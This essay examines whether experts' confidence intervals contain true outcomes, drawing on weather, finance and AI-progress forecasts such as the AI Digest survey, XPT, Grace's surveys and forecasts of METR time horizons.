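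However, these wins come from narrower intervals, not better calibration. In the 49 studies, the average p-value on the held-back questions was 0.43 for the weighted mixtures and 0.54 for the equal ones, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. In the 33 studies, the weighted mixtures had about twice the information, which corresponds to intervals about half as wide. An analyst who needs precise answers may accept a small loss of accuracy, but one mainly worried about overprecision has little reason to prefer the weighted mixture. In a study with ten calibration questions, each test uses only two, so neither average is strong evidence of good calibration.

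How the analyst combines the experts can matter more than the weights. Suppose one expert gives a 90% interval of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging their fractiles produces an interval of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either and ignores their disagreement. Mixing their probabilities spreads the combined distribution over both ranges. Averaging fractiles scored below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies, while mixing with equal weights never scored below 0.04. Since most of the individual experts failed, the disagreement between them probably supplied much of the width their own intervals lacked.

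### Bounds first, confidence second

Another approach is to improve the intervals before combining them. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) developed a four-step procedure in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then states how confident they are that the interval contains the true value. In the usual three-point procedure, the analyst sets the confidence level in advance and the expert chooses limits to match.

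In two studies, 21 and then 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease. In a third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). If errors are normally distributed, intervals with that coverage are about 78% as wide as they should be, a much smaller error than most research on experts has found.

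Comparing this 68% with earlier studies doesn't show that the procedure caused the improvement, because the experts and questions were different. The second and third studies provide better evidence, and they suggest that the four-step procedure produces less overconfidence than the three-point one. The estimated effect was 0.61 standard deviations, but its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing. An improvement is plausible because people have been found to judge intervals better than they produce them, and the four-step procedure asks the expert to judge an existing interval. It also separates the interval's width from the stated confidence level, which many people seem to ignore when choosing their limits.

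### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the best counterexample to the general pattern. *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975) reports experiments in the US National Weather Service's offices in Denver and Milwaukee. Five forecasters gave 50% and 75% intervals for high and low temperatures 12 to 36 hours ahead, as part of their normal shifts. To build each interval, they chose a temperature that the outcome was equally likely to be above or below, then divided each half into two equally likely parts, and so on.

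| Office | Forecasts | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 75% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 132 | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Milwaukee | 432 | 53.9% | 79.4% |

Neighboring days share weather systems, so there are somewhat fewer independent outcomes than forecasts, but still many more than in a typical expert panel. The forecasters also achieved this coverage with intervals narrow enough to be useful. Their 50% intervals averaged about 6°F wide, compared with about 15°F for intervals based on the previous five years' temperatures for the same month.

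Four other forecasters in the same offices did worse on a different task. They chose a median and then gave the probability that the temperature would fall within a 5°F range and a 9°F range around it. In Denver, they gave average probabilities of 60% and 80%, but the ranges contained the temperature only 46% and 66% of the time. The Milwaukee forecasters were closer. They gave 47% and 72%, and the ranges contained the temperature 40% and 66% of the time. This reverses the laboratory finding that people do better when someone else sets the interval. Only two forecasters per office did this task, so differences between individuals may explain the result just as well as the format does.

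### Financial executives

The coverage of financial executives' intervals is much further from the stated level. In the survey by Ben-David and colleagues, executives' 80% intervals for stock market returns had 36% coverage, and those who were miscalibrated about the market were similarly miscalibrated about their own firms. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) studied 14,800 forecasts that chief financial officers made over 12 years. The forecasts were of one-year returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They were neither too high nor too low on average, so the intervals missed mainly because they were too narrow.

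*Overconfident CFOs*, from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, puts the actual spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles of market returns at 42.2 percentage points. If returns were normally distributed, 36% coverage would imply intervals about 15 points wide. The period included the 2008 financial crisis, which few people expected, but the executives also underestimated the spread in calmer years.

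Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even if we count only the ten non-overlapping one-year returns in a decade. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals would contain four or fewer of ten independent returns less than 1% of the time.

### What separates the good cases from the bad?

Feedback is the most obvious difference. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's temperature learns the answer within a day or two and can make hundreds of similar forecasts in a year, whereas an executive waits a year to learn a single return. Boutros and colleagues found that executives widened their next intervals considerably after a miss, but their intervals were still far too narrow over the 12 years.

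Learning the outcome quickly isn't enough to give experts good coverage. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study of currency forecasts one day and one week ahead, in which the 90% intervals of both experts and novices contained the actual rate only 40% to 56% of the time. Currency experts see exchange rates every day, but they can learn whether their intervals are too narrow only if they write them down and count the misses. The weather forecasters had more relevant practice, because the Weather Service had issued probabilities of rain since 1965 and the forecasters in each office averaged more than five years' experience of probability forecasting.

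Murphy and Winkler's data don't prove that practice was responsible. Murphy and Winkler found no improvement between the first and second halves of the experiments, and the forecaster who seemed to do best had the least experience, a year and a half. The forecasters who assigned probabilities to fixed ranges had similar jobs and feedback but were still overconfident. Intervals may also be easier to set for temperature than for financial markets, because the typical size of a forecast error changes less from year to year.

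Training might replace some of this practice. McKenzie and colleagues also describe a study of professional auditors who estimated account balances after detailed training in probability and could revise their answers. Their 98% intervals had 93% coverage, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. The study had no untrained group, so we can't separate the effect of the training from that of the auditors' familiarity with accounts.

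## How have forecasts about AI done on this test?

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents came from its newsletter and its followers on X, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. On seven questions, respondents could add an 80% interval to their best guess. The research group Epoch AI later published the coverage of those intervals.

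| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Coverage of 80% intervals | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% | 146 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% | 149 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% | 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% | 132 |
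| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% | 111 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% | 130 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% | 111 |

Together, the intervals contained the outcome about 702 times in 906, or 77%. That is much better than people do in most experiments, but there were only seven separate outcomes. If the 906 intervals were independent, 77% would be almost two standard deviations below 80%, which would suggest mild overprecision. If we treat the seven coverage figures as a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for average coverage is about 67% to 87%. So these respondents were probably not grossly overprecise, but we can't tell from the survey whether they were slightly overconfident or slightly underconfident.

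The respondents who gave intervals may also have been unusually careful. Only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid interval, and those who skipped it may be less used to thinking about uncertainty.

The coverage figure for OSWorld is probably too high. Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3% and corrected it to 72.6% after writing the analysis, but the appendix that reports coverage still uses the old number. The corrected outcome is further from the median forecast, so it probably falls outside more of the intervals. The error has little effect on pooled coverage, which would still be 75% if coverage on OSWorld fell to 70%.

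Revenue has the lowest coverage, but a single surprise can make most forecasters miss together even if the group is calibrated. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. Most of the intervals that missed were therefore probably too low, and moving them up would have helped, as would widening them.

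### An earlier contest on benchmarks

Forecasters did worse in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. They used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June 2022 and in each of the next three years. For June 2022, their combined forecast was 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both scores fell outside the 90% intervals, so the intervals covered two of the four outcomes. Calibrated forecasts would do that badly about 5% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

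Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain the miss on MMLU. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated that without the limit, his own interval would have had about a 40% chance of containing the outcome. One miss in four would be unremarkable, since a calibrated forecaster has at least one miss 34% of the time.

The limit is a poor explanation for the miss on MATH. Lifland had not reached it on that question, and the forecasting group Samotsvety, using a different tool, put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, four years after that score was reached. But the miss depended on a single day, because a model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the date the forecasts resolved.

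A year later, Hypermind's interval for MATH contained the outcome, but its forecast for MMLU was again far too low. Steinhardt had made his own forecasts a month before Hypermind's closed, and the outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. So at least one forecaster, with no more information than Hypermind's forecasters, had allowed for the MMLU score that they missed.

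### When errors in opposite directions cancel

Percentiles like Steinhardt's give more information than a count of hits and misses, because the outcomes of calibrated forecasts should be spread evenly across them. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked for this even spread in 69 resolved questions from a set that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Metaculus, a forecasting website, had combined its users' predictions into one distribution per question.

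Prieto used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of outcomes that fell below each percentile and the share that should have. Across all 69 questions, that gap was small enough to be due to chance. But the forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

Suppose that 20 benchmark outcomes are spread evenly between the 50th and 100th percentiles of their forecasts, and 20 computing outcomes between the 0th and 50th. The 40 outcomes together are spread evenly across all percentiles, so the 80% intervals have 80% coverage. Yet the median forecast was too low for every benchmark outcome and too high for every computing outcome, which an analyst can see only by separating the categories.

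The pooled test is also weak at detecting narrow intervals. With 69 outcomes, it rejects calibration at the usual 5% level only when the largest gap reaches about 16 percentage points. If 17 outcomes fell in the bottom tenth of their forecasts, 17 in the top tenth, and the other 35 evenly in between, the largest gap would be about 15 points. The forecasts would pass, even though their 80% intervals contained only 51% of the outcomes. The binomial check would reject the same intervals, because 35 hits is about six standard deviations below the expected 55.

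Prieto's data show some sign of this problem. When a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. In calibrated forecasts, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median fall that low. Overly narrow intervals could produce this pattern, but so could badly misplaced forecasts for computing and publications. Prieto also doubts that some of these questions measure AI progress. Several concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations.

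### The price of computing power

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included more direct questions about computing for AI. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) combines the answers of about 30 superforecasters into 90% intervals by taking the medians of their 5th and 95th percentiles.

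The interval for computing power per dollar at the end of 2024 was about 0.36 to 1.5 billion billion operations. Epoch AI estimates that the best chips had already reached 4.2 billion billion by 2023, nearly three times the top of the interval. The question was about the lowest price reached by the deadline, so if that estimate is right, later price changes could not bring the outcome back inside the interval.

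The forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 had a median of $35 million and an interval of $10 million to $70 million. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022, which is inside the interval. The outcome would still fall outside it if any run cost more than $70 million by the end of 2024.

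Progress on the tournament's AI benchmark questions was also faster than participants had forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
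| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we read these as the chances of progress at least this fast, three of the four outcomes fell outside the superforecasters' 80% intervals, but only the Olympiad result fell outside their 90% intervals. For the experts, only the Olympiad result fell outside the 80% intervals, and none fell outside the 90% intervals. All four outcomes were above the forecasters' medians, so the forecasts were too low and possibly also too narrow.

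### Why dates are hard to check

Measured coverage can also be misleading for forecasts of when something will happen, because early arrivals resolve first. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for the arrival of 20 milestones. About two should arrive before their intervals begin, 16 inside them and two after they end. The first four arrivals might be two early misses and two hits, which would put measured coverage at 50%. Once only the two late milestones remain, measured coverage will be too high, at 89% (16 hits in 18), as with the bridges that opened late.

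Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the XPT superforecasters' 90% interval for the arrival of advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' from 2029 to 2097. An arrival before 2035 would fall outside the superforecasters' interval, but no one can confirm that the interval contains the arrival date until 2035 at the earliest.

Even forecasts for a single year have this problem, because a prediction that something won't happen that year can fail in any month but can't be confirmed until the year ends. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She revisited her predictions five months before the year ended because she thought this one had already failed. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes the case as more ambiguous than she first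 assumed.

An analyst can avoid the bias by counting only the intervals whose final date has passed, or by asking forecasters for a quantity on a fixed date, as the AI Digest survey did.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI experts about 32 milestones. The experts gave the years by which they thought each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, calls the range from the 10% year to the 90% year a 90% interval, but it is an 80% interval.

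Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 and found only one miss. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human Angry Birds players by then, but it had not. He lists 11 other milestones as achieved, so coverage was 11 of 12, or 92%. The absence of early misses is encouraging, since those should show up first.

The grading involved some judgment. A second table in the same article marks two of the 11 milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from video, as not yet achieved. Without them, coverage is 9 of 10.

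Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly different experts. By the time Alexander checked, nine of the 32 milestones had happened, eight of them before their 80% intervals began. Coverage among those nine was 11%, which is misleading because most of the other 23 milestones could not yet count as hits or late misses. A fairer comparison uses all 32. If the experts were calibrated, about three milestones should happen before their intervals begin, and eight or more would do so only about 1% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

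Even this overstates the evidence. At least three of the nine milestones had already happened when Grace asked about them, including a poker AI's victory over top players in 2019. Those misses show that the experts were out of date, but are weak evidence of how they judge an uncertain future. Without those three, there are five or six early misses among 29 milestones. A calibrated panel would have at least five early misses about 16% of the time and at least six about 6% of the time. Five of the nine milestones also arrived together, when ChatGPT was released three months after the survey.

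Alexander suspects that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. The experts' median dates were typically three years later in the second survey than in the first, as if the experts were partly giving a number of years that sounded reasonable whenever someone asked. An answer of "about six years away" happened to be much more accurate in 2016 than in 2022.

### A check that needs no outcomes

Some overprecision is visible before any forecasts resolve. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) asked readers about 30 questions. For half of them, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Carlini planned to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how accurate their predictions had been.

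When many people answer the same question, an analyst can find the value that lies in the most intervals. Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score and give 90% intervals of 10–20, 15–30, 25–40, 35–60 and 50–80. No score lies in more than two of these, so at least three of the intervals must miss, whatever the score turns out to be. If no value lies in more than half of the intervals, at least half must miss.

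One such question doesn't prove that the group is overprecise, because calibrated people sometimes miss together. But the analyst can find the highest possible coverage for each of many questions and take the average. If that average is well below 90%, the group's intervals are too narrow. The check can't show that a group is calibrated, since people who agree may all be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to two forecasts. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's 90% intervals with Epoch AI's 80% intervals for the yearly growth of spending on AI training and for the rate of algorithmic progress. The two intervals for each quantity don't overlap, so at least one of them must miss the true value.

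### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

Some of the newest forecasts concern a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimates how long its software tasks take human experts, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it as

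$$\text{80\% horizon} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of $h$.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left in the year, this result was already above the public's median and within 25 minutes of the other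 two.

The experts' and superforecasters' medians will probably turn out too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a review of her own forecasts, Cotra writes that the 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% horizon doubled just once between May and December, it would pass six hours. Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was clearly too low.

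A low median doesn't show whether the panel's intervals were too narrow. A result of six hours would be a hit for a panelist whose 80% interval ran from two to eight hours and a miss for one whose interval stopped at five. The panel's quartiles for artificial general intelligence do form a 50% interval. Assuming most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists, the median expert gives a 25% chance that they will do so by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Like the other long-range dates, this interval can't count as a hit until more than a decade from now.

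The time horizon will resolve much sooner, but METR's estimates are themselves uncertain. METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its tests contain relatively few tasks that the newest models cannot do, which makes long horizons harder to measure. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it sometimes measures models well after their release or skips them entirely. Anyone checking the panel's intervals therefore needs a rule for models released in 2026 but scored in 2027.
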